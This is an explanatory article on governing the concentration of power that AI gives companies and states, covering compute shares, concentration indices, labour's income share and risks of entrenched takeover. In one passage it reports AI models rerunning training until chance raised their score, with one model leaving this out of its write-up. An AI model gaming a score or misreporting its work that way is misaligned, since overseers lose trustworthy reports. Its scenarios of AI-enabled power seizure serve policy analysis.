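# Progressive governance of AI power concentration

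## What does it mean to govern AI power progressively?

Under progressive governance of AI power, governments track how much power AI gives to particular companies, states and groups, and apply stronger rules, duties or taxes as that power grows. The approach borrows from competition law, tax policy, AI safety regulation and constitutional law. It mainly addresses slow change, in which an actor gains power year after year through individually lawful steps.

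For example, at the end of 2023, ChatGPT's developer OpenAI had computing power for training and running its AI models (compute) equal to about 103,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit of compute. This rose to 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. These estimates come from *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a data release by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI. The world's stock of AI compute grew more slowly, roughly tripling in 2025 while OpenAI's quadrupled. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI ended 2025 with 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute, a larger share than a year earlier.

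OpenAI got there by renting data centres, raising money and selling its products. None of those acts in itself breaks competition law. The US competition regulator, the FTC, explains that a firm may lawfully win even a monopoly through better products or business skill, and that the law forbids only improper conduct that excludes rivals. No particular size automatically makes a US firm an unlawful monopoly, as the Congressional Research Service (2005) noted.

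Small differences in growth add up quickly. Suppose OpenAI and its rival Anthropic together hold 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total. Their share would multiply by 1.33 each year, doubling in two and a half years and reaching about 80% within five. Epoch AI offers this as a naive illustration, and chip supply may well not keep up. OpenAI could also lose its lead even as the top group keeps pulling away from everyone else. Google DeepMind may have had as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025, and Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year against OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

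### Power, concentration and disparity

Sociologist Max Weber's *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1922) defines power as the probability that one actor can carry out its will "despite resistance", regardless of the basis for that probability. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by AI governance researchers Imogen Stead and Hobbs, adapts this for AI by defining power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it wants, even when others resist.

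In 1957 the political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power*, made the idea more exact. Imagine a man on a street corner who commands all drivers to keep to the right. They do, but he has no power over them, because they would have kept right anyway. A policeman who turns the traffic left at a junction where it normally goes straight does have power. Dahl measures the amount of A's power over B, for some action x, as the difference between two probabilities:

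M = P(B does x, if A acts) − P(B does x, if A does not act)

If the Senate has a 0.4 chance of raising taxes after the president appeals for an increase on television, and a 0.1 chance without the appeal, then M is 0.3. An M of zero means A has no power over B, and a negative M means A's efforts make B less likely to do what A wants. Money, chips and market share do not appear in the formula. Dahl calls such resources the base of power, which is "inert, passive" until someone finds a means of using it.

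A firm can have a great deal of market weight and little political power. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) shows that Anthropic and OpenAI together reached $105 billion in annualized revenue by August 2026, and that Anthropic had nearly caught up with OpenAI. Yet in February 2026 the US government designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" during a dispute in which the company feared its models could be used for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. In September a federal appeals court let the label stand by two votes to one, which leaves the Pentagon free to remove Anthropic's models from its systems (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic's revenue seems to have given it little protection. What protection it had came from the courts, where a judge in California had found a parallel action against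 the company illegal.

The Pentagon, by contrast, sells no AI model but can shut a leading developer out of defence work. Private actors can also have political influence without a share of the market for models. According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), the venture-capital firm a16z backed super PACs (US campaign groups that can spend without limit) that aimed to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers behind them.

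It is harder to say how much power such money buys. *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) cites The Intercept's count that the two leading AI networks spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose one congressional candidate, Alex Bores, who had written a New York bill to regulate AI. Bores lost, but measuring the money's power in Dahl's terms requires knowing how likely Bores was to lose without it, which the spending totals cannot show. The record looks poor in the general election. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that crypto and AI groups together spent $250 million on the midterms, and that most of their money in competitive races backed losing candidates.

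Power is concentrated when a few actors hold a large part of the power in a market, a country or the world. Power disparity is the difference in power between two specific actors or groups, such as AI companies and universities. The two can move in opposite directions. If Anthropic catches up with OpenAI, the disparity between them disappears, but their combined share of the world's compute may still be growing.

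Disparity is the more demanding idea because it requires a comparison. *The AI Power Disparity Index*, by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, proposes a way to measure such gaps. It treats power as a relation between two actors and rejects a single score for any one company's total power. Dahl had seen the same difficulty. In his example, a professor can get ten students to sit a Friday exam, and the police can keep about half of the students who park nearby from overstaying the time limit. Dahl thought no one could say which has more power, because no valid scale combines what people do, how many do it and how likely they are to do it.

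### Whose power?

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable AI models of its time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from cloud firms. Five hyperscalers, the largest owners of cloud data centres (Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle), control about two-thirds of the world's AI compute, by Epoch AI's count. The cloud firms in turn depend on chip firms. Nvidia took 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, Stead and Hobbs report. A frontier developer may therefore have great power over its customers but little over the cloud firms that supply its compute.

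Open-weight models reduce developers' control over AI because anyone can download a model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and run it without permission. These models trailed the best closed models by about four months in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and by six to seven months in cyber capabilities that October. Running them for millions of users still takes a lot of compute, so they shift some power from developers to cloud owners as well as to the public.

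Governments regulate AI, buy it and can turn it on their own citizens. But the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, cautions in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* that they often lack the power people attribute to them. Comparing countries is different from comparing governments, because a country's position includes its firms. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. These comparisons include the public as workers, voters and users.

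A regulator who compares only companies with governments would miss small groups gaining power inside them. A chief executive with a few aides, or a president with a loyal security service, can gain power over colleagues while the institution as a whole gains none over its rivals. *Extreme power concentration*, published by 80,000 Hours, predicts that AI will make this easier because leaders won't need to persuade staff they can replace with AI systems.

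### Three senses of "progressive"

"Progressive" here refers to how a rule is structured, not to the political left. Writers on AI use the idea in at least three ways.

Some duties increase with an actor's size. A driver with an ordinary car licence needs a further test to drive a heavy lorry, because the lorry can do more damage. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a similar proposal, under which a US statute on frontier AI would cover large developers, regardless of the particular model or use.

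Other measures escalate over time as an indicator worsens. During a drought, a water company may first ask households to save water, then ban hosepipes, then ration supply, and it lifts the restrictions once the reservoir refills. The restrictions depend on the level of the shared reservoir rather than the size of any household. A government could use the hyperscalers' share of world compute as a similar indicator, provided that it fixed the triggers in advance.

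The third meaning comes from taxation, where a progressive tax has a rate that rises with the amount. Under an income tax of 10% on the first $10,000 and 30% on everything above it, someone who earns $20,000 pays $4,000, or 20%, and someone who earns $50,000 pays $13,000, or 26%. A flat tax also takes more dollars from the richer person, but the same fraction from both.

These designs fail in different cases. Suppose ten medium-sized firms, each just under the size limit, together buy most of a country's compute. Duties tied to firm size would apply to none of them, but a measure tied to overall concentration would cover them. If instead one firm grows quickly in an otherwise open market, a duty tied to its size applies at once, while overall concentration may barely change at first. A law should probably combine the two.

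Unlike all of these, a uniform rule applies equally to firms of every size, so none can avoid it by staying small. The ban on false advertising, for example, binds both a corner shop and OpenAI. But if every AI developer had to pay for an outside audit, the cost would be trivial for OpenAI and might put a start-up out of business. Lawmakers who want one rule for everybody tend to have to choose between a burden too heavy for the smallest firm and one too light for the largest.

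A one-off intervention, such as a court-ordered break-up, can be far more drastic than any of these. But it usually follows a finding of wrongdoing, and if the separated parts become as powerful again, the authorities must start over. Milder remedies can also be one-off. According to the FTC, a court found that Microsoft had illegally maintained its monopoly in operating systems, and the company settled by agreeing to stop certain conduct. The settlement would not have become stricter if Microsoft's power had later grown by lawful means.

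Progressive measures don't require a finding of fault, so the main objection to them is that they burden firms for succeeding. This objection has prevailed before. According to the Congressional Research Service, US senators tried to introduce "no fault monopolization" in the 1970s and failed.

### Extreme concentration and the case for early steps

Most concentration of power is familiar, and much of it is reversible, as when dominant firms lose their markets or governments lose elections. Stead and Hobbs call a concentration of power "extreme" only if it meets three conditions. First, AI enables a single actor or a small group to acquire great power, which may be economic, political, military or over what people know and believe. Second, that actor or group uses the power to severely disempower a majority of people. Third, the disempowerment becomes structurally entrenched, so that the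 new order reinforces itself and nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

Acquisition, in their account, can be gradual, when a company or country builds a lead that helps it get further ahead. It can be rapid, if AI systems that improve AI suddenly open a gap between competitors, or instantaneous, if someone hacks the systems or seizes them by force. Disempowerment might take the form of a coup, mass surveillance, the loss of most income from work, or control over the information people receive.

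Entrenchment sets these cases apart from ordinary monopolies and dictatorships. Heads of state have always needed generals, intelligence chiefs and officials who could turn against them, and company heads have needed boards and senior executives. Loyal AI systems could take those people's place. Ordinary people have had leverage because rulers and employers needed their labour, spending and military service, but automation could remove each of these needs. Values built into AI systems might also persist after a leader dies.

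Regulation also relies on every one of these checks. An audit needs employees who will talk, a tax needs officials who can collect it, and a break-up needs a court whose orders the losing side obeys. If the checks weaken as an actor's power grows, the same measure works better early than late, and past some point it may not work at all.

80,000 Hours illustrates the point with an invented company, Apex AI, whose systems come to run a government council's security, data analysis and advice. When the president proposes to block a merger that would give Apex 60% of the compute behind US AI, the council's economic models predict collapse, and the proposal "dies quietly". The president still has the legal power to object, but by then depends on Apex's own systems to judge whether objecting is wise.

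The argument works best when power concentrates gradually, because introducing measures in steps takes time, and someone who seizes a military's AI systems in a day leaves none. Extreme concentration may also never happen. 80,000 Hours lists several reasons why, including that AI may prove less capable than expected, that competition may keep spreading it, and that voters and existing institutions may respond well enough unaided. Early measures would then impose burdens without preventing anything. This seems a good reason to start with light measures, such as reporting duties, and hold back heavier ones until the indicators justify them. Strict early limits on companies carry a further risk, since closer government oversight could make it easier for officials to grab power themselves.

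The approach also does not require equal power. *The AI Power Disparity Index* states that its goal is not to reduce its measure to zero, because some differences are natural and desirable. For instance, governments should arguably have more power than technology companies to pass regulations. A firm that leads because customers prefer its product also has a fair claim to its lead. One workable test, which follows from Stead and Hobbs's third condition, is whether the people on the weaker side can still contest the arrangement through votes, courts, rival suppliers or the freedom to leave. Their ability to contest it may matter more than the size of the gap.

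Progressive governance of AI power draws on the ideas of people who disagree about what the problem is, and it is not a settled doctrine. Competition lawyers look at markets and conduct. The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* argues that market power is only part of the problem and that technology companies are rewriting social and political foundations. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) counts AI itself as a fourth centre of power alongside people, the state and enterprises. Researchers who focus on the extreme cases also disagree. In *New 80k problem profile*, Rose Hadshar warned readers not to take the 80,000 Hours profile she wrote as a consensus view, because some of those who fear a deliberate seizure of power worry mostly about the head of an AI company, and others about a head of state.

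## Why might the gaps between actors grow?

AI would widen gaps in power for years only if being ahead made it easier to get further ahead. In many markets, leads shrink instead. A restaurant that does unusually well attracts imitators, and its extra profit soon disappears. AI could help those ahead pull further ahead in several ways, some supported by a few years of data and others mostly by reasoning about AI systems that nobody has built yet.

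### Training costs and the revenue loop

Training a model costs a developer the same amount whether the model ends up with a thousand users or a billion. Economists call this a fixed cost, and it favours larger developers. Suppose a model costs $5 billion to train and each customer costs another $100 a year to serve. To break even in a year, a developer with 10 million customers needs $600 from each, while one with 100 million needs $150. The larger developer can undercut the smaller one, or charge the same price and spend the extra profit on its next model.

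Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the cost is fixed. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that compute would cost the company $50 billion in 2026, three times the previous year's bill. But some of that compute answers users' requests, and that part of the bill rises with use. A trained model also loses its edge much faster than a factory does, so the developer has to keep paying to train new ones. The cost probably keeps small firms out more than it protects the leaders from each other.

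Revenue can then lead to more revenue. A better model attracts customers, their payments and the investment they attract buy more compute, and that compute is used to build a better model. The step from revenue to compute is easy to observe. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. In April alone, it signed deals with Amazon and Google for several more gigawatts of capacity. It also agreed to rent an entire data centre, with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, from xAI, a competitor. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are the most likely cause of a rise of about 30% in the hourly price of renting an AI chip, which smaller developers also have to pay.

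It is less certain that more compute leads to better models. Anthropic reportedly spent just over 40% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in both 2024 and 2025, and still nearly caught up in revenue by August 2026. So the loop can help a challenger as well as a leader. At present it seems to be widening the gap between these two firms and the rest more than the gap between the two.

### How far can the leaders' share rise?

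Epoch AI's illustration, in which two labs start with 20% of the world's compute, shows both how fast such a loop could work and why it would have to slow down. If the labs quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, their share grows by a factor of 4/3 a year. From a starting share s₀, the share after t years is

s(t) = s₀ × (4/3)^t

and it doubles after

t = ln 2 / ln(4/3) ≈ 0.693 / 0.288 ≈ 2.4 years.

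The limit exists because the world's total includes the labs' own compute. If no old chips go out of service, the world adds twice its existing stock when the total triples. Labs with a share s of that stock add three times their own, or 3s. They therefore need 3s/2 of all the new compute, or one and a half times their current share.

| Year | Labs' share at the start | Share of the year's new compute they need |
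|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 30% |
| 2 | 27% | 40% |
| 3 | 36% | 53% |
| 4 | 47% | 71% |
| 5 | 63% | 95% |
| 6 | 84% | 126% |

In the sixth year, the labs would have to buy more chips than the world makes. Long before that, they would be bidding against companies that use chips for other things, such as Meta, which needs many to choose what appears in Instagram feeds.

From then on, the labs could grow only about as fast as the world's total. Epoch AI estimates that spending on AI chips and data centres will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of gross world product. For the labs to keep quadrupling after that point, this spending would have to more than double every year. Epoch AI considers that feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

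The doubling time is also very sensitive to the growth rates. If the labs grew 3.5-fold a year instead of fourfold, their share would take 4.5 years to double, and if they grew threefold, it would not change. The fourfold rate comes from two years of data on OpenAI, and the threefold rate comes from one year of worldwide data. Epoch AI says that one year is too little to establish a trend, though it expected similar rates in 2026.

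### AI that speeds up AI research

A lab with the best model can also use it to build the next one. If this made research much faster, a lead of a few months might widen even without extra revenue.

The labs use their models heavily. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 the company's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to its codebase. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research staff were getting 3.1 workdays of effort from AI agents for every human workday. People still had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

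Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that Anthropic applies to its own organisation, explains why all this code may speed up progress much less than the raw numbers suggest. If AI does a fraction p of the work k times faster, the whole process speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/k).

If AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster, the work as a whole goes 3.6 times faster. Even infinitely fast AI could not make it more than five times faster while people did the other fifth at their old pace. Anthropic has found that human review of code has already become a bottleneck. OpenAI expects that compute may become a more important constraint as other bottlenecks ease. If so, automated research would favour the labs that already have the most compute.

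Carrying out a whole research project is a harder test than writing code. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 to invent a way to improve a model after its main training run. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. Owen and Bye compared the results with a method humans had recently invented, unknown to both models, in which an AI teaches itself from its previous mistakes.

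Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after a correction for its slower training, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Both models also repeated near-identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Sol left this out of its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned it only in passing. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is "far from automating AI R&D", but that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have done.

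Anthropic has a more impressive result on the narrower problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's full ability. A team of AI agents closed 97%. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

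Differences in how well each lab's AI does research matter more for the gap between labs than whether AI can do research alone. When the AI company Prime Intellect ran its own test of automated research, it saw no fundamentally new method from any model, but it found large differences between models at every stage, from choosing experiments to interpreting noisy results.

Rivals can often rent a good model, so a lab's advantage lasts only while it keeps its best one to itself. Anthropic's staff, for example, used its Mythos Preview model before outsiders could. The most important conjecture in the argument is that such a head start compounds from one generation of models to the next, but no public evidence yet shows that this has happened.

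### Lock-in of customers and suppliers

A lead lasts longer if customers find it hard to switch. For simple uses of a model, switching takes little work. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes trying a new model from the Chinese developer Moonshot by pointing an existing tool at a different web address. This worked because Moonshot's service accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's.

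Agents that work inside a company for months could be harder to replace. An insurer might connect one developer's agents to its claims files, train its staff to work with them and learn which of their mistakes to look out for. It would have to redo much of this with a new supplier. There is little public data on how often this stops firms from switching. Anthropic's revenue tripled in a quarter, which could hardly have happened if most customers had been unable to leave other developers, although some of that money must have been new spending.

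Developers can also reserve suppliers' capacity in advance. When a cloud company contracts to supply one developer with several gigawatts, newcomers can't rent that capacity. These contracts are not exclusive, though. Amazon and Google, Anthropic's main compute partners, have both also signed deals with OpenAI.

### From wages to capital

AI may also move income from people who work to people who own capital. When an employer replaces a clerk with software, the clerk's pay goes to the software's owners, to the employer's shareholders or, through lower prices, to customers. Nearly every adult can sell some labour, but far fewer own much capital. In a hypothetical country of 100 people, everyone earns the same wage and ten people own all the capital. If wages make up 60% of national income, those ten receive 46% of it: 6% as wages and 40% as returns on capital. If wages fall to 50% of national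 income, the ten receive 55%.

Workers' share of US income has reached record lows. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 52.8% of business output in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since its series began in 1947. The Commerce Department's measure, pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, fell to 49.6% in the third quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which this measure is below half.

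Most of the decline in labor's share of income came before modern AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure was 63.9% at the start of 2000, according to Popular Information. Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department's measure fell from 58% in 1980 to 51.4% in the third quarter of 2025, while corporate profits rose from 7.2% of income to 11.7%.

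It is less clear whether the decline has sped up. The Commerce Department's figures imply a drop of 1.8 points in the latest year, compared with 6.6 points over the previous 45 years. But FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) shows that the Bureau's measure fell by only 1.6%, or less than one percentage point, over the same year.

Economists also disagree about how much AI has contributed to the decline in workers' share of income. S&P Global (2026) describes technological change, and AI in particular, as a leading contributor since the pandemic, and quotes an economist who sees the returns "going largely to shareholders, not workers". ITIF, a US technology policy think tank, objects that corporations don't receive all of the remaining income. For example, the national accounts count as income the rent that homeowners would pay if they rented their own homes. Rental income rose 92% between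 early 2015 and early 2026, while wages and salaries rose 68%. This is a good reason not to treat the whole decline as a transfer to the owners of AI.

The larger worry is AI that could do most jobs. Rose Hadshar, in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, argued that such AI would tie wealth and power together more closely. Today, a billionaire who wants a lot done has to find willing people with the right skills, and organisations become inefficient beyond a certain size. With such AI, they could pay for more compute and run more copies of the AI. Hadshar added that she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration if AI stayed at its current level.

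AI is still some way from replacing skilled office staff. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models real tasks from their own workplace, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as they would a colleague's. The best two models scored 65% on average. A firm could use such a model to hire fewer people, but it would still need someone to find and fix the model's mistakes.

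### What works against the leaders

All of this matters less if others can copy the leaders cheaply, and so far they have done so within months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched the scores of the best open-weight models. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The real lag may be longer, since labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

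How far open models appear to lag depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. The trend is even less certain. *How far behind is open-source AI?* shows the lag falling from nearly ten months in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months. But *How far behind are open models?* found the smallest gap in January 2025, a month after that reported peak. Epoch AI's average has risen slightly, from three months in an earlier estimate to four months since January 2026. Open-weight models seem to be months rather than years behind, but it is unclear whether they are catching up.

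The gap in capability can also grow while the lag in time stays constant. Anthropic reports that the length of the tasks AI can reliably complete now doubles about every four months, down from every seven. At the new pace, a model three months ahead could handle tasks about 68% longer than its follower could, compared with about 35% longer at the old pace.

Open-weight models limit what the leaders can charge. According to Interconnects, a newsletter that covers these models, the cost of a task drops sharply once an open model can do it, while the best closed models keep "unlocking even more valuable tasks". In October 2026, Moonshot charged $2 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $10 per million of output, half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. One of OpenAI's models cost the same as Moonshot's, so closed developers compete on price too. Lower prices help customers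 and leave the leaders with less profit to spend on compute.

The top of the rankings changes quickly too. When Willison tried Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it second, behind Claude Opus 5.5. By 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led a related index that Raschka used. On Epoch AI's index in October, Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place, and Google was closer to the top than at any time since February. This turnover makes it harder for any one developer to dictate terms to its customers. But much of it is among the same few companies, and a change of leader does not reduce their combined share of compute.

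Research methods spread through published papers, and now through the models trained on them. In another part of Owen and Bye's experiment, OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human invention, which it had probably memorized from its training data. It still fell short of the original. A follower who has read about a method may therefore need a good deal of skill and compute to make it work.

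### When gaps grow, hold steady or close

The leading labs' share of compute will keep rising as long as revenue and investment let them add compute faster than the world's total grows. The share levels off when the two growth rates are equal, which could happen at 30% or 70%. If customers or investors stop paying enough, the share falls, because labs that rent most of their compute can't keep it if they can't pay for it.

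If followers stay three months behind leaders in capability, the ratio between them stays the same while progress is steady and shrinks if progress slows. The gap grows if progress speeds up or if companies like Moonshot stop releasing their weights. The gap could also grow out of public view if a lab used its best model for research for longer than the few months followers need to catch up.

The gap between workers and owners depends largely on whether AI mainly replaces people or mainly makes their work more valuable. Owners gain in the first case, while workers in the second could keep their share of income or even win some back. The income gap would also narrow if many more people owned capital.

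These gaps need not move together. By Raschka's measure, Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind the closed models when its weights were released. Yet Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers three days after the July 2026 launch because it had run out of computing capacity. Releasing the weights let other organisations with enough chips run the model themselves.

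## How can the concentration of AI power be measured?

Governments can measure the concentration of AI power only indirectly, by counting chips, sales and users. Competition authorities have standard ways of turning such counts into a measure of concentration.

### Combined shares and the HHI

The simplest measure is the combined share of the k largest actors. If s₁ is the largest actor's share, s₂ the next largest and so on, it equals

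C_k = s₁ + s₂ + … + s_k

By this measure, AI compute has become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. The comparison ends in 2025 because the figures for early 2026 were not yet final.

A combined share doesn't show how the leaders divide it. Five firms with 14.2% each hold 71%, but so do one firm with 67% and four with 1% each. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) separates these cases by squaring every actor's percentage share before adding them up:

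HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + s_n²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) is the sum of the squares of every actor's percentage share of a market. It is near 0 when many small actors share the market and 10,000 when one actor has everything. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024) gives the example of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20%, which produce an HHI of 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600. If five firms hold 71% of a market and many tiny firms hold the rest, the HHI is about 1,010 when the five are equal and about 4,490 when one has 67% and the other four have 1% each. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized actors that would produce the same result, so a market with an HHI of 2,000 is as concentrated as one split equally among five firms.

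For AI compute, the calculation starts with Google, which owns about a quarter of the world total according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The other four hyperscalers then have 46% between them, or 11.5% each if they are equal. Together the five contribute

25² + 4 × 11.5² = 625 + 529 ≈ 1,150

Epoch AI has no full breakdown of the smaller owners, who hold the remaining 29%. If thousands of them share it, they add almost nothing and the HHI stays at about 1,150. If a single owner held all of it, that would add 29² = 841 and raise the HHI to about 2,000.

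US merger guidelines treat a market as highly concentrated when its Herfindahl-Hirschman Index is above 1,800, which lies between these two bounds. The five hyperscalers' shares alone are therefore not enough to determine whether ownership of AI compute is highly concentrated by this standard.

Other evidence makes the upper bound very unlikely. An owner with 29% would be larger than Google, which Epoch AI considers the largest owner, and all Chinese companies together own only just over 5%. If nobody outside the five has more than 11.5%, the HHI is highest, at about 1,450, when two other owners have 11.5% each and a third has 6%. Differences among the four smaller hyperscalers could raise it slightly, for example by about 60 if they had 17, 12, 11 and 6%. The HHI for world ownership of AI compute is therefore probably between 1,000 and 1,800, the range that the Department of Justice calls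 moderately concentrated.

### What the 1,800 line means

The threshold for a highly concentrated market is a policy choice that has changed over time. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Guideline 1* explains that the agencies set it at 1,800 in 1982, raised it in 2010 and returned it to 1,800 in 2023. The 2010 threshold was 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024), so even the upper bound for AI compute would have fallen below it. WilmerHale's *Here to Stay?* (2025) reports that the heads of the antitrust agencies confirmed in February 2025, after the change of administration, that the 2023 guidelines remained in effect. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026*, a guide for lawyers, still treats them as current.

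The guidelines apply to mergers, and a high HHI alone is not illegal. When firms with shares a and b merge, the HHI rises by 2ab, because (a + b)² is larger than a² + b² by that amount. The agencies presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the HHI by more than 100 and either takes the HHI above 1,800 or gives the merged firm more than 30% of the market. The firms can rebut this presumption.

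Suppose Google merged with one of the owners with an 11.5% share. The HHI would rise by 575 to about 1,730, still under the threshold, but Google's new share of 36.5% would trigger the presumption anyway. If Google instead reached 36.5% by buying chips year after year, neither test would apply, because there would be no merger. To cover such gradual growth, a government can use the formula from merger law but has to write its own rule.

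The agencies also calculate shares within a defined market, and "all the AI chips in the world" may not be such a market. Google, for example, uses many of its chips for its own products and never offers them to customers. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the supply chain, reviews economists' warnings that concentration alone is not a reliable measure of market power and that results depend heavily on how broadly the market is defined. For instance, national concentration in product markets rose between 1990 and 2014, while local concentration fell.

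The same problem arises with AI. Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 imply an HHI of about 2,220 for compute use if the five best-resourced frontier labs are treated as the whole market. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia has 83% of AI chip sales by value, which alone contributes almost 6,900 to the HHI for that market. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) looked at links between 740 organisations in AI compute and hardware, and its result is equivalent to an HHI of only 540.

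| What is counted | HHI | Above 1,800? |
|---|---|---|
| World AI compute by owner, if the last 29% is scattered | 1,150 | No |
| World AI compute by owner, if one owner has the last 29% | 2,000 | Yes |
| Compute used by five frontier labs, as a separate market | 2,220 | Yes |
| AI chip sales by value | At least 6,890 | Yes |
| Links between compute and hardware organisations | 540 | No |

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* still describes its network as highly concentrated, because the top tenth of organisations account for 85.5% of the total. Both descriptions are fair, since 74 organisations are a small part of 740 but could still give a customer plenty of choice. However, the study counts connections rather than how much business passes through each one, so its HHI is a poor guide to market strength.

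### How Epoch AI estimates who owns the chips

No public register of AI chips exists, so Epoch AI estimates how many chips each manufacturer has sold, mostly from revenue and prices, and then works out who bought them. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue, but not how much each one spends, so Epoch AI relies on analysts for that breakdown. Bloomberg's analysts, for example, attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft and 9.3% to Meta.

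Epoch AI then checks the results against the companies' reported capital spending. If Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue had stayed at 11% in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's spending while Meta was investing more heavily in AI. That seemed implausible, so Epoch AI raised the share to about 13%. To show how uncertain the totals are, it runs a simulation many times with different plausible values for each input, then reports the median and a range that covers 90% of the results. For Google's own chips, called TPUs, the estimate is almost 4 million H100 equivalents, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million.

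The evidence is thinner for some companies than for others. For Oracle's purchases in 2024, Epoch AI had only one research firm's estimate. The Chinese total leaves out smuggled chips and any computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Ownership can also be unclear, since Epoch AI may attribute a data centre to a technology company when outside investors own part of it through a joint venture.

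Converting every chip into H100 equivalents adds another approximation. Epoch AI compares the maximum number of simple calculations each chip can perform per second, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100s. But chips also differ in memory and software reliability. Epoch AI notes that the conversion works best for training models. It may therefore be less accurate for chips that mostly answer users' requests.

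Epoch AI estimated in an earlier newsletter that the five hyperscalers' share had risen from around 60% to about two-thirds, and the current figures are 63% and 71%. The revision raised the estimated level by about four points, half as much as the eight-point rise over the period, but barely changed the rise itself. This suggests that a regulator should trust trends within one version of the data more than comparisons between versions.

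Some published figures conflict. Stead and Hobbs write that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of AI compute. If so, Meta and Oracle would have about 4% between them, but Epoch AI estimates that Meta alone owned roughly a tenth.

Data on AI compute also go out of date quickly. At 2025's rate of growth, a regulator using year-old figures would put the industry at a third of its present size.

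### Owning, using and controlling compute

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so they hardly appear in the ownership data. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.58 million and Anthropic 1.19 million. Meta's frontier lab used about 1 million and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, 615,000.

OpenAI's share of the world's working compute is estimated at 10% to 15%, because nobody knows exactly how many chips were running. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by then, but new chips take time to install. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running and OpenAI used 11% of them. If it takes six months, about 12 million were running and OpenAI used nearly 15%.

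The ranges for DeepMind (1 million to 2.5 million) and OpenAI (1.25 million to 2.2 million) overlap, so a rule that applied only to the largest user of compute could bind the wrong company.

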